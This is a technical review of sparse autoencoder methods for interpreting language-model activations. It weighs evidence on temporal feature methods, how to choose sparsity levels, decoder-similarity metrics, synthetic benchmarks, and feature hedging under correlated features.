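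It is also unclear how much information the predictable part holds. It made up 74% to 81% of the reconstruction by length but explained only 11% to 17% of the variance, while the novel part explained 64% to 66%. The trained method thus attributes much less of the variance to context than one would expect from the earlier figure of 80%. Lubana and colleagues explain the gap between length and variance by proposing that slow-moving context dominates the average activation and the novel part follows the changes. However, a component identical on every token would produce the same gap, since it would add length but no variance, and context would predict it trivially.

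### Slow and fast signals

The main evidence that the split is useful comes from separating each story's activations into slow and fast components. Lubana and colleagues used a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into oscillations of different frequencies, and chose the cutoff so that the two components had equal energy. They compared the pattern of similarities between tokens in each component with the pattern in each method's codes. A score of 1 means the two patterns match.

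| Codes | Similarity to the slow part | Similarity to the fast part |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Temporal Feature Analysis, novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |

Lubana and colleagues conclude that ordinary SAEs mostly capture the fast part. The table equally supports the milder conclusion that an SAE puts slow and fast information into a single code, which can therefore be only moderately similar to either half. The novel code is less similar to the slow part than any of the SAEs' codes are. A fairer test would score the predictable and novel codes together, but the published table doesn't include that score. The method still separates slow and fast information that an SAE leaves together, which is useful even if the SAE contains both.

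A related test measured how winding a path the codes traced through chat conversations. The predictable codes scored 2.0 and the SAEs scored between about 25 and 32, but the raw activations also scored about 25. An SAE is supposed to describe the activations, so a winding path is not obviously a fault in the SAE.

### Stories, misleading sentences and word grids

To test this on text with known event boundaries, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5 write 50 short stories with abrupt event changes and mark the start of each event. They measured the cosine similarity between the codes for pairs of tokens. The predictable codes were much more similar within an event than across events, while the novel codes and the SAEs' codes generally had low similarity in both cases.

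Some of this effect is built into the method, because averaging over earlier tokens makes neighbours alike. If the codes were independent noise at every token and we averaged the last ten, neighbouring tokens would share nine of the ten codes and have a similarity of about 0.9. Tokens five places apart would share five codes and have a similarity of about 0.5. Tokens in the same event are closer together on average, so even these noise codes would be more similar within events than across them. The similarity maps in the paper are better evidence, because they show blocks that seem to end where events end, and a plain running average would blur those edges. A comparison with a running average of ordinary SAE codes would show how much the attention layer adds.

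The other test used garden-path sentences, which lead readers into a wrong interpretation. In "The old man the boat", most people take "old man" to be a person and only later realise that "man" is the verb. GPT-5 wrote 50 sentences of this kind and an unambiguous version of each, such as "The sailors man the boat". Lubana and colleagues averaged the codes over the subject, the verb and the object. They reasoned that good codes should relate the verb to the subject about equally strongly in both versions, and more strongly to the object. The predictable codes behaved almost identically in the two versions, while the SAEs' codes and the novel codes changed considerably.

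Their paper describes this as parsing the sentences correctly, but the test can't establish that. A language model processes text from left to right, so it computes its activation at "man" before it reaches the words that settle the interpretation. As Lubana and colleagues acknowledge, that activation can at best represent both interpretations. The predictable code for "man" is also an average over earlier tokens, so it may be stable only because it depends little on the words that differ.

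A smaller experiment provides evidence about what the language model uses. The researchers placed nine unrelated words on a three-by-three grid and gave the model a random walk of 500 tokens through neighbouring words. After enough of the walk, the model begins to predict neighbouring words, although it can't have learned the grid in training. The predictable codes reproduced the grid clearly, while the SAEs' codes reproduced it only partly. When the researchers replaced the current word's predictable representation with another word's, the model's predictions changed consistently with the grid for four of the nine words. Such edits worked in essentially none of the SAEs. For two of the four words, editing the novel code also had an effect. Four out of nine is a modest success rate, but the effect of an intervention is harder to explain by smoothing than a similarity score is.

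### A loss that links neighbouring tokens

An SAE can drop the independence assumption and still keep its whole code sparse. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2026) starts from a Matryoshka SAE and reserves 20% of its latents for high-level information, such as the topic of a passage. These latents are trained to reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, and the other 80% account for what remains, such as parts of speech. An added loss term encourages the high-level latents to stay similar from one token to the next.

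Simply penalising every change would invite the SAE to make these latents constant. Bhalla and colleagues therefore use a contrastive loss, which compares a token's high-level code with the previous token's code and with codes from other texts in the batch. If s is the cosine similarity, the main term for each token is

−log [ exp(s with its own predecessor) / Σ exp(s with each predecessor in the batch) ]

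In a batch of two texts, the term is 0.31 if a code has a similarity of 1 with its own predecessor and 0 with the predecessor from the other text. If all codes are identical, both similarities are 1 and the term rises to 0.69. The term is therefore low only when codes persist within a text and differ between texts.

This method gives a cleaner test of the independence assumption than Temporal Feature Analysis does. All the SAEs in the comparison had K = 20 and about 16,000 latents, so differences in sparsity can't explain the results. On Gemma 2 2B, the new SAE explained 75% of the variance, the same as a Matryoshka SAE and one percentage point less than BatchTopK. Bhalla and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the SAEs' codes for exam questions. The classifiers trained on the new SAE's codes were significantly better at identifying the subject of a question and which question a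 token came from, and almost as good at identifying parts of speech.

The contrastive loss trains codes to identify tokens from the same text, so some of the improvement on "which question" is expected. The improvement on subjects is more convincing because the loss doesn't use subject labels. In another test, averaged over 30 features, amplifying the new high-level latents changed the content of the model's output and left it more coherent than the same intervention with other SAEs did.

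The new SAE's codes were not much smoother overall. Bhalla and colleagues measured how sharply active latents change between tokens, with lower scores meaning smoother codes. On Gemma 2 2B, the new SAE scored 0.13 over all latents, compared with 0.14 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.13 for BatchTopK. But its high-level latents scored 0.10 and its low-level latents 0.15, while the Matryoshka SAE's scored 0.15 and 0.12 respectively. The new term seems mainly to sort persistent and fleeting information into different latents. Ordinary SAEs may therefore already contain most of the persistent information, in a form that is harder to use.

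A trainer who links tokens also has to decide how long features should last and how many of them should last, and these decisions are as hard to make before training as the choice of K. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random one up to about 25 places earlier, on the smaller Pythia 160M model, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 0.11 and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 0.10. Assigning half of the latents to high-level information had a similar effect.

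### What an independent prior still allows

A prior over codes penalizes codes with low prior probability but doesn't rule them out. Since activations already carry context, a "courtroom" latent can fire on every token of a passage about a trial, even though the prior assigns such a run almost no probability. This explains why the ordinary SAEs somewhat resembled the slow part of the signal.

Assuming that tokens are independent does harm when a single activation isn't enough to determine the code. With perpendicular directions and an L1 penalty of λ = 1, a projection of 0.3 leaves the latent at 0, even if the projection stays at 0.3 for a hundred tokens. A projection of 0.3 on one token might be noise, but a hundred in a row almost certainly are not. A prior under which features tend to persist could apply a smaller penalty to a latent that is likely to be active given the surrounding tokens.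 If the penalty fell to λ = 0.2, the best value for the latent would be 0.2 instead of 0.

A lower λ for every latent would also recover this feature, but it would let more noise through elsewhere. No single sparsity setting can distinguish a weak feature that persists from brief noise of the same size. This shows most clearly that assuming independence is a separate error from choosing the wrong L0. The error matters most for weak features, but neither Lubana and colleagues nor Bhalla and colleagues measured how many features a language model represents this weakly.

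Temporal Feature Analysis only partly avoids the problem, because it still assumes that the novel codes are independent over time. Lubana and colleagues concede in the preprint that one could reasonably reject this assumption. When a story moves from a trial to a car chase, for instance, the first few tokens of the chase are likely to carry related new information. They suggest that later versions allow some correlation between novel codes.

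The case against independence may also depend on the layer. Temporal Feature Analysis worked best in the middle of the network. When the researchers trained it on layer 26 of Llama 3.1 8B, about 81% of the way through, the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction. They suggest that late layers discard context the model doesn't need to predict the next token. If so, they add, the assumptions of ordinary SAEs are arguably right for late layers and wrong for earlier ones.

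## Whether the right sparsity level can be found

Trainers have to choose a λ or a K whatever they assume about neighbouring tokens. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so they must either calculate the sparsity level before training or judge it from the data and the trained SAEs.

### Why nobody can calculate it beforehand

If latents follow a Laplace prior, then λ = 2σ²/b, and a trainer who knew the noise level σ² and the latent scale b could compute λ, but nobody observes either value. A language model computes practically the same activation every time it reads the same text, so the "noise" in an activation is whatever the trainer decides the latents need not explain. In a photograph, by contrast, noise has a physical meaning, because the camera adds random errors and rounds each pixel to one of 256 values. The scale b can't be measured in advance because it describes latents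 that don't exist until training has finished.

Theory gives a range of suitable values for λ, but the range depends on quantities that are just as hard to know. Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, studied signals that are sums of exactly k directions from a true dictionary, plus noise. They proved that with enough data, and directions that don't overlap too much, the loss with an L1 penalty has a local minimum near the true dictionary, provided that λ is neither too large nor too small. Let m be the strength of the weakest active feature, ε the greatest length of the noise vector, and μₖ the largest total overlap between one direction and any k others. In the most favourable case, their limits reduce to

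2ε / (1 − 2μₖ) < λ ≤ m/2

(Their loss halves the squared error, so their λ is half of this one.) Suppose m = 1 and μₖ = 0.25. If the noise has length at most 0.05, any λ between 0.2 and 0.5 satisfies both conditions. If the noise can reach 0.15, the lower limit rises to 0.6, which is above the upper limit of 0.5, so no λ works. To use the formula, a trainer would also need to know the overlaps in the true dictionary, but that dictionary is what the SAE is supposed to find.

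The guaranteed maximum distance from the true dictionary also shrinks as λ decreases, so the best choice is the smallest λ allowed at that noise level. Without noise there is no lower limit, since even a tiny penalty favours the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that fit exactly. But the theorem requires μₖ to be at most 1/4. SynthSAEBench has 34 active features on average in 768 dimensions, where two directions typically overlap by about 0.03. Even 34 overlaps of that size add up to about 1, so the theorem doesn't cover such data.

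A sparsity level that suits one SAE may not suit another. In the 50-feature synthetic model, the best L0 was 11 for an SAE with 50 latents and about 7.6 for one with 25. The best L0 also depends on the training text, because the true L0 is the sum of the features' firing frequencies. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso halved the firing probabilities in SynthSAEBench, they also halved the L0 of their SAEs, from 25 to 12.5. They could do this because they had set the probabilities themselves, whereas a trainer who switches from news articles to computer code doesn't know how the frequencies change.

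### Estimating sparsity from the data

We can't find the right sparsity level by minimizing training loss, because reconstruction error falls as more latents fire. Testing on new text doesn't help much either, because an SAE computes a new code for every activation, and a larger K gives that code more freedom on new text too. Held-out data is more useful in ordinary regression, where a model with too many parameters fits its training data well but new data badly.

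Some researchers therefore add a second criterion. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) describes TopK SAEs for images with an extra sparsity penalty. The method tries several penalty weights and, among those that don't worsen reconstruction, keeps the one with the highest average monosemanticity, a score for how consistently a latent responds to one concept. The trainer still has to choose K. The method also assumes that the score is reliable, but Heap and colleagues found that interpretability scores for a large language model hardly differed from those for a copy of it with random weights.

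Bayesian statistics has a more principled criterion, the marginal likelihood. It is the probability of an activation averaged over all the codes that the prior allows:

p(x | D, σ, b) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz

A flat prior has no automatic advantage. Probabilities must add up to one, so a prior that assigns probability to activations that never occur leaves less for those that do.

A case with one latent shows that the data can contain enough information to determine λ. Suppose we know the latent's direction, and the projections on it are Laplace values plus Gaussian noise. Their variance is 2b² + σ². Their excess kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are, is 0 for a Gaussian distribution and 3 for a Laplace distribution. For the mixture it is

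3(2b²)² / (2b² + σ²)²

If the measured variance is 1 and the excess kurtosis is 0.75, then 2b² and σ² are both 0.5, so b = 0.5 and λ = 2.

For a real SAE the integral is intractable, and the answer would also depend on the Laplace assumption. If real latents follow some other distribution, the calculation only finds the best-fitting Laplace distribution, which doesn't determine an L0.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu et al., 2025) avoids the integral by minimising an upper bound on the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood. Its encoder gives each latent a mean and a standard deviation s, draws a random value z from that Gaussian, and passes (1 − s)z to the decoder. The encoder can set s to 1 for latents an input doesn't need, which removes them from the reconstruction, while s falls towards 0 for the latents it does need. The model learns the noise variance along with its other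 parameters, so the number of active latents can differ between inputs without any λ or K. A standard variational autoencoder lacks the factor 1 − s, so unneeded latents would add noise to the reconstruction, and the model therefore tends to ignore the same latents on every input.

Lu and colleagues prove that the solutions that minimize their loss recover data spread over several low-dimensional manifolds, and they report sparser codes for language-model activations without reduced accuracy. But the method counts dimensions, and that number can differ from the number of active features. If the strengths of two features always rise and fall together, the features vary along a single line, so one active latent is enough for both.

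### The shortest description

Another approach is to choose the code that describes the data in the fewest bits. *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle* (Ramírez and Sapiro, 2010) does this for photographs, counting the bits needed for the dictionary, the codes and the reconstruction errors. For each image patch, the algorithm starts with an empty code and repeatedly adds the latent that shortens the description most, stopping when no latent shortens it. It then removes dictionary directions that use more bits than they save. On one collection of photographs, 250 directions remained.

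We can estimate what this criterion would mean for an SAE with 32,768 latents on activations with 2,304 coordinates. Going from 200 to 201 active latents adds log₂(32,568/201), or about 7.3 bits, to say which latents are active. Let us allow 5 more bits for the strength of the new one. If we encode the errors as Gaussian, lowering the squared error by 1% saves

(2,304/2) × log₂(1/0.99) ≈ 16.7 bits

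so the new latent has to lower the error by about 0.7% to be worth its cost. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 gives a reduction of only about 0.07% at that point. If the same curve held here, the shortest description would have roughly 15 active latents. This is a rough figure, since it borrows a curve from another model and depends on how we encode the errors, but it is far below most of the L0 values that trainers use.

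More seriously, the shortest description may not use the network's own features. A single "French poetry" latent takes fewer bits than separate "France" and "poetry" latents if the two features often occur together. Minimizing description length therefore encourages the same merging as setting L0 below its true value.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) later applied description length directly to SAEs in a method called MDL-SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method can't select an L0 for an SAE of a given size, because it compares only SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction.

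### Overlap between latents

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose decoder pairwise cosine similarity, or c_dec, which a trainer can compute from a finished SAE without labels. It is the average of |cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)| over all pairs of dictionary directions. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million such pairs.

The idea is that at the wrong L0, many latents pick up parts of the same features and so become more alike. Suppose latent i should represent feature fᵢ but also contains a part γᵢ of a common feature g:

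dᵢ = √(1 − γᵢ²) fᵢ + γᵢ g

If all the features are perpendicular, two such latents have a cosine similarity of γᵢγⱼ, while clean latents have a similarity of zero. Any mixing shared by at least two latents therefore raises c_dec.

On the 50-feature data, c_dec was lowest at the true L0 of 11 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. For SAEs with only 25 latents, it was lowest at the expected L0 of 7.6. With the 50 features in only 40 dimensions, so that their directions had to overlap, the minimum was still at roughly 11.

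The proof compares a clean dictionary with a mixed one and doesn't involve L0, so the evidence that the minimum marks the true L0 comes from these experiments. Some wrong dictionaries also have a low c_dec. If we rotate two perpendicular feature directions together by 45 degrees, they stay perpendicular but no longer match the features. A correct dictionary can also have a high c_dec if the true features overlap. For example, seven weekday latents spaced evenly round a circle each have a cosine similarity of 0.62 with their neighbours. This overlap wouldn't move the minimum if it were the same at every L0, but the number of latents an SAE uses for such a circle may well depend on L0.

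The average can also hide mixing that affects only some latents. In 2,304 dimensions, unrelated directions overlap slightly by chance, so c_dec is about 0.017 even without mixing. The table shows how much shared mixing adds to this baseline.

| Latents that contain part of g | Size of that part (γ) | c_dec |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.0166 |
| all | 0.1 | 0.0185 |
| all | 0.2 | 0.0404 |
| one in ten | 0.2 | 0.0169 |

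When one latent in ten is badly mixed, only one pair in a hundred consists of two mixed latents, so c_dec barely changes. The measure is therefore best at finding widespread mixing, which occurred in the 50-feature experiments when L0 was too low.

### Sweeps on two language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested c_dec on real activations from layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many L0 values, three at each L0. To measure SAE quality independently of c_dec, they used sparse probing, in which a simple classifier tries to detect a labelled concept using only a few latents. The more than 100 tasks came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025), which found that SAEs generally did worse than classifiers trained directly on the activations.

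For Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. For Gemma, it rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range above that, with its minimum somewhere in that range. In both models, probing results were best at an L0 of about 200, the "elbow" below which c_dec climbs steeply. In a further sweep on layer 12 of Gemma, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU.

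Published SAEs tend to be much sparser. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that, among SAEs listed both on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and in the SAELens software library, most of those with a recorded L0 had an L0 below 100. They conclude that the L0 of most SAEs in use is too low.

The sweeps are fairly good evidence that an L0 of 10 or 20 is too low for these SAEs, but much weaker evidence that 200 is correct. According to the argument for c_dec, it should reach its minimum at the right L0, but the point that agreed with probing was the elbow of the curve, and people may disagree about where the elbow is. All the SAEs in the two main sweeps had the same number of latents, so the sweeps don't show how the best L0 changes with size. Many public SAEs have a different size or come from a different model, and a lower L0 may be right for some of them.

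Probing is also an indirect measure. A classifier with access to 16 latents, as in the layer 12 sweep, can undo some mixing by combining them. For example, it can still isolate f₁ from the wrong directions f₁ − ½f₂ and f₂ − ½f₁. The tasks cover only concepts that have labelled datasets. The layer 12 scores ranged from roughly 0.78 to 0.84, so L0 made a modest difference to how well the latents detected these concepts.

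Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept several of these limits. They recommend using c_dec mainly to rule out clearly wrong sparsity levels, and combining it with probing where labels exist. They think it will be most useful for SAEs trained on biology or chemistry models, where labelled tests are scarce.

Training SAEs at a range of sparsity levels takes time but is often practical. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained SAEs of several types at six L0 levels from 50 to 820. On two GPUs, the 30 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B took about 17 hours, and the 30 for Gemma 2 9B took about 60. Repeating this at every layer of a large model would take a lot of compute.

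### One level for latents with different needs

The average L0 can be right while individual latents fire too often or too rarely. Suppose feature A has a strength of 10 when active, and other features can push its latent up to 3 when it is absent. Feature B has a strength of only 2, and interference on its latent never exceeds 1. A's latent needs a threshold between 3 and 10, and B's needs one between 1 and 2. A BatchTopK SAE has a single threshold for both latents, which can't fall in both ranges. At a threshold of 1.5, A's latent can fire when A is absent, and at 3.5, B's latent never fires.

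Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of this problem in Gemma. They projected activations onto the dictionary directions of BatchTopK SAEs and plotted how often each value occurred. A latent that mixes parts of many features should respond weakly to many unrelated activations, so they expected mixing to widen the peak around zero. The peak was wide at L0 values of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a second hump appeared at projections above 10. They suspect that at 750 some latents had become cleaner while others had become more mixed. The plot combines all latents, so it can't confirm that explanation.

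On layer 12, JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs on probing at high L0, and their c_dec rose much less. Their thresholds also varied more across latents as L0 increased, which fits the idea that different latents need different cutoffs. If so, the type of SAE affects how much harm a wrong average L0 does.

### Methods that adjust sparsity during training

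Some methods automatically reach a target sparsity level, but the trainer still has to choose the target. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) describes a controller that raises λ when the codes are less sparse than the target and lowers λ when they are sparser. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a similar controller on SynthSAEBench to train L1 and JumpReLU SAEs to a given L0. These controllers remove the need for repeated runs.

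Approximate Feature Activation SAEs, by Lee and colleagues (2025), choose the number of latents for each input. The method assumes that features are nearly perpendicular, so the squared length of an activation is roughly the sum of the squared strengths of its features. The SAE can then keep adding latents until their combined length is close to that of the activation. In SynthSAEBench, activations have an average length of 28 and features have an average strength of about 4.5, which suggests 28²/4.5² ≈ 39 active features, compared with a true average of 34. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that these SAEs end up with a much higher L0 than most people consider practical. The loss also has an extra weight that may affect L0, so users may still be choosing the sparsity level indirectly when they set that weight.

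JumpReLU SAEs sometimes find the right sparsity level without being given a target L0. On the 50-feature data, a wide range of penalty weights gave an L0 close to the true value of 11. A simplified calculation suggests why. If features are perpendicular, dropping an active feature of strength m adds m² to the error and lowers the penalty by λ, so the SAE should keep the feature whenever m² is greater than λ. If every active feature has a strength of at least 1, any λ between 0 and 1 would give exactly the true L0.

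This depends on a gap between the weakest active feature and zero. If the strengths of active features instead range evenly from 0 to 2, the SAE keeps 95% of them at λ = 0.01, 75% at λ = 0.25 and 50% at λ = 1, so L0 changes steadily with λ. Nobody knows whether language models have such a gap. Someone training an SAE could plot L0 against λ and look for a range where L0 hardly changes, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso demonstrate the effect only in synthetic data.

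They also tried to minimise c_dec automatically during training. Every 100 steps, their procedure changes L0 slightly, estimates whether c_dec rose or fell, and uses the result to choose the next change. L0 has to start high because an SAE trained at too low an L0 may not recover. Above the correct L0, c_dec is nearly flat, so they add a small bias meant to keep L0 moving down. The formula they give for this bias appears to have the wrong sign, since an optimiser that moves against the gradient would push L0 up. Changes in L0 take many steps to affect c_dec, so the search can easily overshoot. The procedure worked very well on toy data, but on language models it needed a lot of tuning, including of the starting L0, the learning rate, the bias, and limits on how fast L0 could change.

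*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, an online post, describes a way to train an SAE without knowing the right sparsity level. Its toy model has 20 perpendicular features, about 5 of which are active on average. The SAE computes one reconstruction with an L0 below 5 and another with an L0 above 5, and training minimises a weighted sum of their errors. The high-L0 error discourages the mixing of features that helps when too few latents can fire, while the low-L0 error rules out wrong dictionaries that work only with spare latents. With one weighting the latents were still somewhat mixed, but with a weight of 20 the SAE recovered every feature.

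The experimenters could tell that 20 was a good weight because they knew the features. For a language model, a trainer would have to choose the weight and two L0 values on either side of an unknown number. Gao and colleagues used a similar pair of losses, but they measured only reconstruction, so their results don't show how to choose these values.

### Testing the choice on known features

SynthSAEBench lets researchers check whether a method finds a good sparsity level in data much more complicated than that of a 50-feature toy model. To generate one activation, the program draws a correlated Gaussian value for each of the 16,384 features. Each feature fires if its value exceeds its threshold, and the thresholds vary so that firing probabilities range from 0.05% to 40%. The program then enforces the hierarchy and adds up the active features' directions, scaled by their strengths. Chanin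 and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the directions overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

Training an SAE with 4,096 latents on 200 million of these activations takes 15 to 20 minutes on one processor, so researchers can train many. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAEs of each type at every L0 they tested. An L0 of 25 suited most types. This is below the model's true L0 of 34, as one would expect when SAEs have fewer latents than the data has features.

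Higher L0 improved recall (the share of a feature's occurrences on which its latent fires) but reduced precision (the share of a latent's firings that occur when its feature is active). Counting explains part of this. Suppose an SAE's latents match features of which 25 are active on an average input. Even if the latents point in exactly the right directions, firing fewer than 25 per input on average limits recall across all latents, and firing more than 25 limits precision.

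| L0 | Highest possible precision | Highest possible recall | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 60% | 0.75 |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 35 | 71% | 100% | 0.83 |
| 45 | 56% | 100% | 0.71 |

A peak in F1 can therefore identify the L0 at which latents fire about as often as their features, but it doesn't show that the latents' directions match the features'. The benchmark measures this separately, by pairing latents with features and averaging the cosine similarities of the pairs. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made feature strengths more variable, this average rose for every type of SAE, but F1 fell because weak firings became hard to tell apart from interference. Probing on a language model measures only how well latents detect concepts, so it could miss a similar change in their directions.

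The benchmark also shows that a low L0 can reduce quality for reasons other than mixing. At an L0 of 15, many latents in BatchTopK SAEs, and especially in Matryoshka SAEs, almost stopped firing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the poor results of Matryoshka SAEs at low L0 mainly to these nearly dead latents. A different auxiliary loss revived some of them and improved the scores without changing L0. A sweep on a language model could show a similar drop at low L0, and someone who saw only the scores might raise L0 when fixing the training method would work better.

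## Which wrong assumption does more harm

Finding a good L0 does not change the assumption that features are independent, so it would help a trainer to know whether a wrong L0 or a wrong independence assumption does more harm. Comparing them requires data in which either assumption can fail while the other holds. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built such data with only five features. Their inputs have no order, so the comparison covers independence within a token but not between tokens.

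### Five features and two possible errors

The five features have perpendicular directions in 20 dimensions, and each is active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, f₀, has a correlation of ρ with each of the other four, which are uncorrelated with one another. The SAEs are BatchTopK, whose prior treats latents as almost independent. This prior is wrong whenever ρ is not zero, and the sparsity level is wrong whenever the SAE's L0 is not 2.

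| Correlation ρ | L0 of the SAE | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or −0.4 | 2 | the SAE recovers all five features | reported |
| 0.4 or −0.4 | 1.8 | the latents for f₁ to f₄ each contain part of f₀, with the sign of ρ | reported |
| 0 | 1.8 | no mixing | reported |
| 0 | 2 | the SAE recovers all five features | inferred |

The last row is an inference, because the paper doesn't report that case. The inference seems safe, since the only change is to remove the correlation from a case where the SAE already succeeds.

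In this model, neither a low L0 nor a correlation corrupts the latents' directions by itself. With uncorrelated features and an L0 of 1.8, the SAE must miss about a tenth of the features' occurrences, but its directions are correct. The view that the sparsity level is a free choice would therefore be right about low L0 if features were independent, but hardly any two concepts in a text are independent.

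When both errors are present, the mixing grows with the size of either one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied ρ from −0.5 to 0.5 and L0 from 1.7 to 2. When L0 was below 1.7, only 15% under the true level, the latents bore almost no resemblance to the features. The pattern was the same when the feature directions overlapped slightly, although an L0 of 1.8 then distorted the SAE too much, so they used 1.9 instead.

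The correlated SAEs with an L0 of 1.8 were initialized with the correct dictionary to show that training itself produces the mixing. If the uncorrelated SAEs were initialized the same way, their result shows only that training preserves a correct dictionary, not that it would find one.

The experiment also covers only low L0. When L0 is too high, an SAE can learn wrong directions, such as f₁ − ½f₂ and f₂ − ½f₁, even if the features are independent.

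### Where the theorem and the experiment disagree

The general theorem in *Sparse but Wrong* predicts positive mixing for every value of ρ, but the experiment showed no mixing at ρ = 0 and negative mixing at ρ = −0.4.

One possible reason is the constant offset, which the trained SAE has and the theorem's SAE lacks. To estimate its effect, suppose there are two features, i and j, each with its own latent. Suppose also that all strengths are 1 and that an SAE with an L0 of 1.8 drops one in ten occurrences of every feature, whatever else is active. Feature j is then inactive on 60% of inputs, dropped on 4% and kept on 36%. If the offset contains an amount β of feature j, the reconstruction has 1 − β too little of j when the SAE drops j, β too much when j is inactive, and the right amount when the SAE keeps j. The squared error is lowest at β = 0.04/0.64 ≈ 0.06.

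Tilting latent i towards feature j reduces the error if the reconstruction has too little of j, on average, when latent i fires, and tilting it away reduces the error if the reconstruction has too much.

| Correlation between i and j | Average amount of j missing when latent i fires, without an offset | The same, with the best offset |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.016 | −0.0375 |
| 0 | 0.040 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.0375 |

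Without an offset, the missing amount is always positive, as the theorem implies. With an offset, it has the sign of the correlation, as in the experiment. If each feature is active with probability p and the SAE drops a share q of its occurrences, the missing amount with the best offset is

qρ(1 − p) / (1 − p + pq)

This is zero if either q or ρ is zero, which matches the table of four cases. The pressure to mix is roughly the product of the two errors, so asking which contributes more makes little sense in this model.

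There is some evidence that offsets behave like this. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent features. The latent learned the more common feature exactly, and the offset learned the direction of the other feature, with a length of 0.2, equal to that feature's firing probability.

This explanation is only a possibility. The calculation assumes that whether a feature is dropped doesn't depend on the other features, which is plausible for BatchTopK's shared threshold but not for strict TopK, where latents compete on every input. Training the five-feature SAE with its offset fixed at zero would test the explanation directly. If it is right, mixing should then be positive even for uncorrelated features.

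### When an SAE has too few latents

The five-feature SAE had a latent for every feature, but SAEs for language models probably don't. *Feature Hedging* studies what happens to correlated features when an SAE has too few latents. A latent that should represent one feature also takes on part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own, which the paper calls feature hedging.

Its basic experiment uses two perpendicular features of strength 1 and an SAE with one latent. The first feature, f₁, is active on 25% of inputs.

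| Chance of f₂ when f₁ is active | Chance of f₂ when f₁ is inactive | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | f₁ alone |
| 20% | 0% | f₁ plus about a quarter as much f₂ |
| 20% | 10% | f₁ plus some f₂ with a weak L1 penalty, f₁ alone with a strong one |
| 10% | 20% | f₁ minus some f₂, even with a stronger penalty |

The quarter in the second row is what we would expect from minimising the reconstruction error. In that case f₁ is active alone on 20% of inputs and together with f₂ on 5%. A latent at an angle θ from f₁ captures a squared length of

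0.20 cos²θ + 0.05 (cos θ + sin θ)²

on average, which is greatest at θ ≈ 13.3°. The latent then contains 0.24 times as much of f₂ as of f₁, and the error is 0.038 instead of the correct latent's 0.05.

A strong L1 penalty helps only with the weak positive correlation in the third row. In that case, tilting towards f₂ makes the latent fire on inputs that contain only f₂, and those extra firings increase the penalty. A negative tilt causes no extra firings, so the penalty doesn't prevent it.

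When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent, it learned both features exactly, whether the correlation was positive or negative. This agrees with the first row of the five-feature table, although the two-latent SAEs used an L1 penalty instead of BatchTopK. Correlation was harmless in both experiments as long as the SAE had enough latents and a suitable sparsity setting.

In the 50-feature model, however, narrow SAEs with 25 latents still contained parts of the missing features at their best L0. This is good evidence that dependence between features can do harm even when the sparsity level is right.

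The independence prior is less clearly to blame. The reconstruction error causes hedging, and BatchTopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty, seem to hedge more than L1 SAEs. A prior over codes couldn't stop hedging either, because the missing feature has no latent for the prior to describe. The mistaken assumption is that whatever the latents leave out is noise unrelated to the latents that fire. Setting L0 too low causes the same problem, but only on some inputs, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider their finding a version of hedging.

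### Measuring hedging in a language model

Nobody can compare a language model's latents with its true features, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. They trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both on another 250 million. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, it should lose that part. They define the hedging degree as

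h = average over old latents of ( ‖P_new δ‖ − ‖P_rand δ‖ )

where δ is the difference between a latent's direction in the two SAEs, P_new projects it onto the space spanned by the 64 new directions, and P_rand onto that of 64 random ones.

Among SAEs with between 128 and 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in those with 4,096 latents or fewer, and no SAE had a hedging degree of zero. In a second comparison, L0 ranged from about 5 to 200 with 8,192 latents. Very low L0 seemed to increase hedging in BatchTopK SAEs, but this effect was small compared with that of the number of latents.

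This is the closest anyone has come to ranking the two problems in a real language model, and it suggests that a shortage of latents matters more than a low L0. But the measure is biased towards that conclusion. Adding 64 latents makes an SAE with 128 latents 50% larger, but one with 65,536 only 0.1% larger. In the large SAE, the new latents are likely to represent rare features related to only a few old latents, so the average change in the old latents would be small even if every one of them contained parts of many other missing features.

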